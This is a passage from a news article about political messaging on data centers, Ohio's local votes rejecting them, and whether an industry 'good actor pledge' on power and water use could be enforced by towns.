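The memo also recommended that candidates support allowing data centers only in communities that approve them by a local vote, and making them pay for their own power and water. According to the committee, voters strongly preferred a Republican who said this to a Democrat who wanted to stop construction and would "lose the AI race to China." The wording of that comparison favored the Republican, and requiring local approval looks worse for the industry after November, when data centers lost all 21 of Ohio's local votes.

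The companies have so far responded with promises, such as the "good actor pledge" that Infrastructure for America released the day after the election. Several of the group's members, including Vantage, mostly build data centers and lease them to other companies.

The pledge is voluntary, and a town couldn't normally sue a company for breaking it. A developer's promise also wouldn't bind the tenant that runs the servers. To get terms a court will uphold, a town would have to write them into a development agreement, a zoning condition, a tax abatement or something similar. The terms would also need to be specific. A limit of 200,000 gallons of water a day is easier to enforce than a promise to avoid straining the water system.
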